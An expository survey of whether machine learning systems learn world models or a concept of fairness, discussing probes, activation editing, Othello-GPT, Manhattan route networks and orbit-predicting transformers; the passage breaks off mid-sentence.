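# Can machine learning systems acquire an abstract model of how the world works and of what fairness means?

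## What it would mean to have a model of the world or a concept of fairness

In machine learning, a system adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training rewards the system for matching data, for example by predicting the next word of a text or giving a photograph the same label a doctor gave it. Researchers disagree about what a system acquires in the process. It might acquire a model of the objects, causes and laws that produced the data, and perhaps a concept such as fairness that it can apply to new cases. Or it might learn regularities that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere.

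A skin-cancer classifier illustrates the second possibility. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) recounts how a research group trained a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The network did well on photographs like those it had trained on, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their collection, the pictures with rulers more often showed cancers, because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO*, a study of how to train such classifiers to ignore the background. A ruler is therefore evidence of cancer in such a collection, but not when a patient lays one beside a harmless mole. Attia and Mukherjee still count rulers among the cues that mislead current systems, along with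 the patient's skin tone and the dark corners that some instruments leave on an image. They also cite an experiment in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

### What the systems are trained to do

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to the result and passes it on. The numbers the units compute for a given input are called the network's activations. Training changes the weights. A loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, over millions or billions of examples. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its answers.

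A language model is a neural network trained on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. To make a chatbot, developers train the model further on sample conversations, then on rankings of its answers by people who favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

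A system trained to predict tokens could still have a model of the world, because its training objective does not fully describe what it does. Later stages of training also add other objectives. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the debate, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot have a model of anything because it only predicts tokens. A low loss does not establish that a system has a model either, because it does not show how the network achieved that loss.

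### World models and heuristics

A state is everything about a situation that determines what can happen next. In noughts and crosses, it is the marks on the nine squares and whose turn it is. In chess, it includes the game's history as well as the position of the pieces, because repeating a position can end the game in a draw. A transition is the step from one state to the next. If someone takes action a in state s, a rule T gives the new state, s′ = T(s, a). A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict or act. It represents the states of some domain, which may be as small as a board game, and how those states change.

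A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives right answers in familiar cases without representing why they are right, such as "if there is a ruler in the photograph, the lesion is malignant". Enough heuristics together can behave exactly like a model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every next board of noughts and crosses by looking up the move sequence in a table. It would never be wrong, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game, so perfect accuracy is not enough to show that a system has a model. No table is big enough for larger domains, and the dispute there is about how much a collection of rules can cover.

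There are many possibilities between a lookup table and a full model of the world. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, that ranks models by the questions they help to answer, using the solar system as an example. A lookup table holds only memorised answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork planetarium, shows where the planets will be at different times, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Answering that question requires a simulator that includes gravitational forces.

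Much of the disagreement over world models is about where on this scale the term begins to apply. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting, which makes the model a simulator or close to one. Li and colleagues use a much weaker definition, which a network could meet while falling well short of Craik's. They want a minimal set of criteria, so they ask only whether the network represents the current state and leave the effects of actions to later work.

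### Three levels of causal question

A simulator comes closer than an orrery to representing causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, and the example of a headache illustrates all three.

The lowest level is association, which is what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. People who took aspirin this morning are more likely than others to have a headache, because most of them took it to treat one. Someone who knew only this correlation might conclude that aspirin causes headaches.

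The level of causal intervention concerns what happens when somebody sets a variable to a value instead of observing that it has that value. If people picked at random are given aspirin, fewer of them will have a headache an hour later. In Pearl's notation, P(headache | aspirin) is the frequency of headaches among people who happen to have taken the drug, and P(headache | do(aspirin)) is the frequency if everyone were made to take it. The two can suggest opposite effects. Here, headaches are more common among people who have taken aspirin, because people take it when they have a headache, even though aspirin relieves headaches.

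A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Suppose Anna took an aspirin and her headache went away. Would it have gone away anyway? Even a perfect experiment may not settle this. If headaches clear within the hour for 60% of people given aspirin and 30% of people given nothing, the drug could have made the difference for everyone who took it and recovered, or for only half of them, with the rest recovering regardless. If aspirin never prolongs a headache, it made the difference for exactly half, but the two percentages cannot establish that aspirin works this way.

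The ruler classifier had learned only an association between rulers and cancer. It would have failed at the second level, predicting the effects of an intervention, because placing a ruler next to a mole does not cause cancer.

### What a concept of fairness could require

Suppose a school gives one pupil fifteen extra minutes in an exam because she has broken her wrist, and gives another the same extra time because his father sits on the school board. Most people would call the first decision fair and the second unfair. A system trained on enough labelled examples could learn to sort such cases, and in the weakest sense, having a concept of fairness means being able to do this. But the system could also sort them with a heuristic, if descriptions of injuries in its training examples were mostly labelled "fair" and descriptions of influential relatives "unfair".

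A more demanding standard is that the system can judge a new kind of case, such as a fire alarm that interrupts the exam in one room but not in the next. One might also require it to give the relevant reasons for its verdict. Here the relevant reason is the writing time the pupils lost, and a system that reaches the right verdict but cites how politely they complained has not understood much. One might further require the system to act on the principles it can explain. If it marks the exam papers and gives better marks for neat handwriting, it is not acting on the principle that handwriting should not count, however well it can explain that principle.

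A system can explain a rule correctly and still break it. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports that ChatGPT correctly explained why a queen cannot jump over a knight in chess, but made that move in an actual game. Such a mismatch is harder to interpret in the case of fairness. A person who knowingly makes an unfair decision still has the concept of fairness, so bad conduct alone cannot show that a system lacks it.

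The larger difficulty is that fairness has no agreed set of correct answers to test a system against. In a board game, the moves determine what is on every square, so a simple program can supply the right answer for any number of test positions. Judgments of fairness come from people, who disagree, and researchers have several mathematical definitions of fairness that conflict with one another. Li and colleagues note that terms such as "is socially toxic" are hard to define formally, so in practice researchers rely on human labellers instead. A system that matches the labels may have learned only what those labellers tend to say. If it disagrees with them, it may be wrong, or it may be applying a defensible view that they do not share.

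Some philosophers think this is less of an obstacle to learning than to testing. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "justice" doesn't refer to any clear object in the world and gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations, so a language model could learn them from it. The objection is that a model might reproduce the statistical patterns these relations leave in text without drawing the inferences that follow from them.

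### Three tests and what each can miss

*Can the structure be read out of the system?* Researchers test this with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a quantity out of a network's activations. Li and colleagues give the idea a precise form. A state of the world w produces an input through some process of observation α, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. The activations contain a model of the world if a simple function g, the probe, recovers from them a simple description φ of the world itself:

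g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice the equation holds only approximately. The probe must be simple because a powerful one can work out the answer itself from activations that merely encode the input, as Mitchell (2025) explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Its success then doesn't show that the model computed the answer. Many researchers therefore restrict themselves to linear probes, which can compute only weighted sums.

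Even a simple probe can mislead, because the structure it finds may already have been in the data. Counts of which words occur near each other contain rough geographical information, so a probe may find the locations of cities inside a language model even if the model's own computation contributed little. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read it directly from the input. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Millière and Buckner cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. A fairness probe could go wrong in the same way by detecting the words people use when they complain.

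A network can carry information that plays no part in its output. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers use activation editing, which means changing the activations while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. They often begin with a concept direction, the direction in activation space along which inputs that express a concept differ from inputs that do not. They commonly compute it by averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other, which gives a vector d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the activations a, giving a + λd. Ablation disables part of the network or removes the component of a along d.

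In an early example from 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its units turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held the unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. A later paper questioned how much this unit contributes to prediction, with unclear results. In language models, erasing the information about whether a subject is singular or plural damages verb agreement, so the models evidently rely on that information.

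An edit that has no effect proves little, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, may store the same information at several layers, and changing one of them may not be enough. An edit that works shows that something in the network influences the output, but the rest of the behaviour may still come from heuristics. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be capable of being wrong. They propose testing this on errors, such as a plural verb produced for a singular subject. If the probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, there is reason to think that the model misrepresented the subject. This test requires an agreed right answer, which grammar supplies but fairness often does not. Steering along a "fairness" direction might also change how a model talks about a decision without changing the decision.

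One test of an abstract model is whether it carries over to new tasks and to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ in kind from the training data. Mitchell describes a system that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bats a ball at bricks. Moving the paddle up or down by a few pixels, a change a human player would hardly notice, made its performance collapse. Millière and Buckner, however, cite models that did generalize. These models were trained only on sentences whose subject and verb were adjacent, but they still got agreement right when many words came between the two.

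The difficulty with this test is knowing which cases are new to the system. Nobody can easily say what is absent from trillions of words of training text, and a system with enough heuristics will handle many cases that look new to the examiner. Failure is ambiguous too, because an incidental demand of the task can make a system fail even when it has the ability being tested. Still, this is the test that the patient with the harmless mole cares about, and the other two matter largely because they help predict its outcome.

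### Where researchers stand

Marcus holds that generative systems do not form robust world models. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable, updatable representation of some set of entities, like the board inside a conventional chess program or the inventory in a video game. He argues that language models have no identifiable representation of this kind, and that they get through chess openings by imitating recorded games, then play illegal moves once the position is unfamiliar. He quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who forced OpenAI's o3 into an illegal move after as few as four moves. Marcus's examples come from 2025 and from models that their makers have since replaced, so they show what those systems did but not what the approach can achieve. They also don't rule out that the network represents the board partially or unreliably. His objection to the evidence from probes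 depends less on when he made it. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that language models encode places and times, and described these encodings as literal world models. Marcus replied in *muddles about models* that finding a correlate of space inside a network is not the same as finding a causal model of space. A probe alone cannot settle whether a network has a causal model, but activation editing can at least partly do so.

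The opposite view is that prediction at sufficient scale forces models to emerge. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, are convinced that something like Craik's small-scale model must lie inside a large language model. Sutskever, whom Mitchell quotes, argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that learns to predict text accurately learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the people and things behind it. The weakness of this argument is its claim that such a model must form. If a huge number of narrow rules predicts the text almost as well, training does little to favor the compressed version, and a network with billions of weights has room for all those rules. Quanta concludes that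 today's systems appear to learn such "bags of heuristics".

Mitchell reviewed the evidence on both sides in February 2025 and found the case for abstract world models in language models not yet strong. She was impressed by the best-known evidence, which comes from a small network trained on the board game Othello, but she took seriously the later finding that the network may track the board using many local rules. She also guessed that people differ from machines here because their limited memory and processing speed force them to compress what they learn into general models, while a large network doesn't have to.

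Millière and Buckner think the answer depends largely on how a world model is defined. Their minimal definition is a representation that preserves the structure of its domain and that the system relies on to succeed, and they think the Othello network appears to meet it. It is less clear whether the network would meet a stricter definition that also required a single coherent model of the whole game, or the ability to play moves out internally before choosing one. They consider it still more controversial whether language models trained on ordinary text represent the real world, even in the minimal sense. But they allow that the later stages of training could help, since human raters reward answers for being factually accurate and not just likely.

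## Predicting Othello moves and Manhattan routes

Othello is a small enough world that researchers can check a system's model of it. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which colour is on a square. Yet a player has to know the current colours to tell which moves are legal.

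### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". The network received each move as one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and was given no information about the board, colours or rules. One version was trained on about 140,000 tournament games, and another on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves. After training, the top prediction of the random-games version was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5% for the tournament version and 93% for an untrained network.

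Memorised games cannot explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that begin with one of them, C5. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% error rate on an untrained network. More powerful probes, with an extra layer of units, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

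To test whether the network used this board, the researchers chose one disc to change in a position and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer so that unedited information would not undo it. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions and counted the mismatches as errors. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edit worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained such a board, so the network cannot have memorised the right moves for it.

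Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she was nevertheless unimpressed at first, because the probes were so powerful that they, rather than the network, might have computed the board from a compressed list of moves. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully rule this out, since training might only make the list easier to decode.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (held by the player whose turn it is), "yours" (held by the opponent) or empty. These probes were right 99.5% of the time, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. The network represents the board from the point of view of the player to move, so a direction in its activations that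 represents black on odd moves represents white on even ones. A linear probe cannot adjust for this change.

The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, the researchers steered the activations at each layer along the "mine" direction for that square. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Mitchell writes that she and her collaborators tried to disprove the claims and failed.

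The board does not explain everything the network does. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect a shortcut, since few squares are empty late in the game and most of those are likely to be legal moves. But editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to run the shortcut and the board computation in parallel.

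### Many local rules

In mid-2024, students in a training programme created by Nanda investigated how the network computes the board. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* reports that they found many rules, each covering a small part of the board. One unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied. Another marks B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Individual rules are sometimes wrong and some contradict each other, but together they almost always produce the right board. The students offered this account of how the network works as a conjecture. Singh, Wen and colleagues automated part of the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), using decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions) to identify units that encode rules of the game.

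Mitchell compares such a network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets with circles upon circles, and contrasts it with an orrery. The network's local rules are mostly accurate, but they are tied to one version of the game and would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board. This is a good objection to the claim that the network has an abstract model of Othello. It is weaker against the claim that the network represents the board, because the students also found the board in the activations, and the network computes it using the local rules.

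The design of a transformer is also a reason to expect this. An ordinary program would go through the game move by move, flipping discs as it went. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer cannot repeat a computation in this way and would need a layer for each move, up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves at once, and applying a large set of rules in parallel may be a sensible way to do that.

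Other architectures learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, and found that the models' internal board features were highly similar. They consider this much stronger evidence for the Othello world model than earlier studies provided. Their results show that the finding is not limited to one small network, but leave open whether the models work out the board by a general procedure or by local rules.

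### Directions through Manhattan

A network can almost always choose a legal move with very little information about the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

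Their remedy is to test longer continuations. Two different states may allow the same next move, or even the same next ten, but some sequence of moves must be possible from only one of them, or they would not count as different states. This suggests two measures. The compression score measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. A pair fails if the network allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after one history but not after the other. Distinction recall uses histories that lead to different states and measures how many of the sequences that separate those states the network recognises.

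The researchers applied these measures to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-west, east". They used pickup and drop-off points from real taxi rides, and trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and on random walks. All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time. Between 96% and 99% of the complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

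The new measures gave different results. The researchers also introduced detours, replacing a turn the network had chosen with another legal turn. They ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT, where a detour is a move the network didn't choose. The last two columns show the share of routes or games that stayed valid.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid without detours | Valid with a 10% chance of a random detour at each step |
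|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The network trained on shortest routes was fragile. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, only 69% of its routes stayed valid. Its training sequences average about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of the routes would include a detour, and about a third failed. This suggests that almost any detour led to an invalid route. The network trained on random walks did much better, with 97% of its routes still valid when half the turns were detours and 74% when three quarters were.

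The training data seem to matter more than the domain. Tournament players try to win and shortest routes have no detours, so these sequences rarely show what happens after a poor move or a wrong turn. Random games and random walks cover far more of the board and the city. The Othello network that Li and Nanda studied most closely learned from random games, and it passes all of these tests.

The best-known image from the study is a street map reconstructed from a network's routes. The researchers sampled 6,400 routes and added a false street to the map only when a route made no sense without one. The map for the random-walks network had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether scattered errors could explain this, the researchers introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was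 much closer to the real one. The researchers concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

They found similar gaps in the language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21.

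### A good map and a lost position

An implausible route can result from a bad map, or from losing track of your position on a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue for the second explanation, based on the activations of the random-walks network. They computed a concept direction for each intersection from the rides that passed through it. Using these directions, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections.

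The network also uses its representations of intersections to choose moves. The researchers let a ride arrive at one intersection, then subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added another's. Both intersections were one move from the destination, but each required a different move. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the right move for the new intersection, compared with only 8% when the edit used random intersections. The researchers also tested whether the network represents the streets between intersections. They inserted an intersection into the activations, fed in a move and looked at which intersection's signal grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets and in the top five for 93%. So the network represents much of how states change, as well as the states themselves.

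On their account, the network gets lost because it stores about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, where the directions representing them overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active. This happens mostly when a long ride is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training. The rides behind the impossible map started a median of 32 moves from their destination, whereas training rides start nine moves away.

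When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under heavy detours rose from 63% to 72%. The improvement supports their diagnosis, although more than a quarter of the detoured rides still failed. In all 146 pairs of histories they inspected from the compression test, both histories pointed to the correct intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. A low compression score therefore does not show that the network mistook one place for two.

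This defence does not apply to the network trained on shortest routes. By the same method, only 13% of its intersections could pass the 90% mark, and a probe for the streets recovered the correct next intersection 24% of the time, compared with 89% for the random-walks network. The 2024 conclusion still holds for the shortest-routes network, even though that network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

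Changes to the network's design and training can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the Manhattan task from using more layers, and its method also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, the one trained this way represented the streets better (95% against 82%) but handled detours only slightly better (78.5% against 77.5%).

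### What the network learns from a few new examples

All these experiments examine a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead gave networks a few examples of a new task to see how they would generalise. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, and the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt is called its inductive bias. If a network has learned to represent Othello games by their board positions, the rule it adopts for a new task should also depend on those positions. The study also applies a more elaborate version of this idea to planetary orbits.

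The simplest version uses a line with five positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can move right, move left or stay. The sequence "right, right, left" takes it to 2, then 3, then back to 2, while "right, stay, stay" takes it to 2 and keeps it there. Both sequences end at position 2, so a learner that uses position must treat them alike.

To test this, the researchers assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the network further on 100 sequences with the labels of the positions where they end, and then ask it to label other sequences. They repeat the procedure with 100 random labellings, each time starting from the original network. Write φ(x) for the position where sequence x ends, and m(x) for the label the network predicts. The two scores are based on how often the predictions for a pair of sequences x and x′ agree:

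respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first score is high if sequences that end in the same position get the same label. The second score is high if sequences that end in different positions often get different labels. Both are needed because a network that always answers "1" would get a perfect first score without distinguishing any positions. Different positions share a random label half the time, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

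On the five-position line, every tested network's top predictions were always legal, but a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state. An LSTM, an older design that updates an internal memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

Training on next moves does little to make a network distinguish all five positions. The walker cannot go left from position 1 or right from position 5, but positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three moves. The network must somehow track steps to detect when the walker has reached an end. When the walker is not at an end, the network can treat the three middle positions as one and still predict the next move perfectly.

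For Othello, the researchers trained new networks on 20 million games and then gave them a new task using random labels for boards. They compared each network with one of the same design that had never seen a game before the new task. The transformer that had learned the game scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.708 and 0.843 for the transformer that had not learned it. Learning to play had not made the transformer any more likely to treat identical boards alike, and it had made the transformer more likely to confuse different boards.

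The comparison looks less discouraging for some other designs. After training on the game, a type of network called Mamba improved its score for respecting state from 0.30 to 0.68, though its score for distinguishing state fell from 0.93 to 0.73. The test is also narrow, since it uses only openings of up to ten moves, all built from rearrangements of the moves that lead to one board. The researchers chose these openings so that a network could not score well merely by noticing that two games contained the same moves in a different order. Still, networks that scored better on the test also did better at learning to answer questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

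When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the full Othello board, the Mamba models often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks were more likely to confuse two states if both allowed the same next moves, and this held for every design tested, both on the line and in Othello. They seem to group states by which moves are allowed next.

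Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, but they think it is compatible with the network having a map. For 91% of the intersections, the stored direction was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group, but individual intersections were still distinguishable. The grouping also makes the network more robust, because if it confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next turn is still legal. In the training run they followed, a smaller network learned to distinguish groups of intersections first and individual ones later. Perhaps a network that learns a new task from 100 examples relies on the groups even when its activations contain the finer distinctions. Running the 2025 test on the random-walks network would help to decide this.

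### How the case fares on the three tests

Researchers can use simple methods to read the current state of the game or route from networks trained on random games and random walks, with near-perfect accuracy. But being able to read the state from a network is a poor guide to how well it performs otherwise. Probes recovered the board from the tournament version of Othello-GPT with an error rate of about 9%, yet that network performed very badly when someone else chose a few of its moves.

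The evidence that the networks use what they represent is stronger. Editing a network's representation of the board or the taxi's position changes its next move in the predicted way, even for Othello boards that no training game could contain. The Othello network's choice of move therefore depends on its representation of the board, even if local rules produce that representation.

Whether the knowledge carries over depends on how much the new task differs from the original one. The network trained on random games handles unfamiliar moves almost perfectly, and the random-walks network tolerates many detours, but both are still finding legal next moves. When the new task was to label whole boards, a transformer gained nothing measurable from having learned the game. However, this was a different network from Othello-GPT, with twelve layers instead of eight.

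## Predicting planetary orbits and learning the law of gravity

Planets follow a law of nature, whereas the rules of Othello are conventions and a street map is a collection of facts. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions long before anyone knew that law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's records to work out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus (one of two points inside the ellipse that fix its shape). He also found how a planet's speed varies along its path and how the length of its year depends on the size of its orbit. These rules predict positions very accurately, but they don't explain why orbits have this shape, and they don't apply to other kinds of motion.

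Isaac Newton's law of gravitation does both. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Since force equals mass times acceleration, the law gives a planet's acceleration at every moment, and Kepler's ellipses follow from it. So do the tides and the paths of comets. On Andreas's scale of models, Kepler's rules are an orrery, while Newton's law is a simulator that can also handle a heavier Sun.

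A system that has learned either description will predict positions well, so researchers need another way to tell which it has learned. Simulated orbits help because researchers know the true law and can generate as much data as they like.

### Fine-tuning an orbit predictor on forces

In the same study as the random-label test on Othello boards, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had up to ten planets and a star with between half and five times the mass of the Sun. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. The network received positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared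 error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. To see whether the network relied on this state, the researchers extended their random-label test to continuous quantities. They created 100 small tasks, each of which was to predict a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state. For each task, they fine-tuned a copy of the network, which means they trained it further, on 100 examples. If the network relied on the Newtonian state, the copies would give similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, they often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

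The researchers then tested whether the network could predict the force itself. They fine-tuned it on the eight planets of our solar system, supplying the true force for 1% of the observations, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also gave the same kind of labels to a simple method that had access to the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar labelled cases. This method predicted the forces well, so the labels were sufficient for a learner that used the right quantities.

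In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems with one planet each. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions in five random samples. The search returned a different formula for each sample. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force depends only on the planet's mass, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came from the method with access to the true state, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

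Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had constructed a separate law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so if it had followed a single wrong law, the search should have found that law five times. The search instead returned unrelated formulas full of nested sines and cosines, which suggests a simpler explanation, that no short formula describes the network's predictions and the search was fitting noise. Under either explanation, the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

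One could object that the task was unfair to the transformer. A planet much lighter than its star accelerates at Gm₂/r² whatever its own mass m₁, so the transformer could not have worked out m₁ from the planet's positions, yet the force it had to predict is proportional to m₁. The comparison method received the masses directly. The researchers partly made up for this disadvantage by including two labelled forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The formula this time was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong. The objection also does not affect the test on our solar system, because there the researchers rescaled the forces so that each planet's largest force was 1.

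Language models have read about gravity, but most of their predictions were poor when Vafa and colleagues tested o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on orbits from five solar systems. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the remaining outcomes. They did not tell the models that the outcomes were force magnitudes. Both masses stay constant within a system, so the outcome multiplied by the squared distance from the sun is the same at every step. A model that recognized this pattern could have completed the list. Symbolic regression fitted simpler formulas to the language models' predictions than to the orbit transformer's. Any of the three models could have stated Newton's law, but they failed to recognize an unlabelled column of numbers as a case of it. The test is small, however, and newer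 models have replaced all three.

### How the network's design affects what it learns

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the transformer's design, starting with the tokens. Vafa's group had divided each axis of space into 7,000 short intervals and given each interval its own token, as if it were a word. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, which is random at the start of training. These lists initially contain no information about which intervals are next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501, so the network has to learn this from the data.

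Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates out of these lists in the trained network that Vafa's group had released. The probe's R² was only about 0.86 on each axis. When they plotted a circular orbit from the probe's coordinates, the points formed four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that a network with such a poor map cannot reliably compute the distance between two bodies, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

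They studied how such a map forms by training small transformers on simple waves in one dimension. The error in the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore makes the error about two and a half times as large, unless the amount of data also grows. With 7,000 intervals, adding data helped less and less, while cutting the number of intervals to 128 improved the map dramatically.

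This may not fully explain the failure, because the probe examined only the lists of numbers at the network's input. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have made up for much of what the input lacked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store the map in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but Vafa's group had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, the network has to use its own predictions as input, and small errors grow until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off. Liu's group therefore added random noise to the past positions while still training the network to predict the true next position, which taught it to recover from small errors. With the right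 amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law. It learned something closer to Kepler's. What made the difference was the context length, the number of past positions the network can see. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

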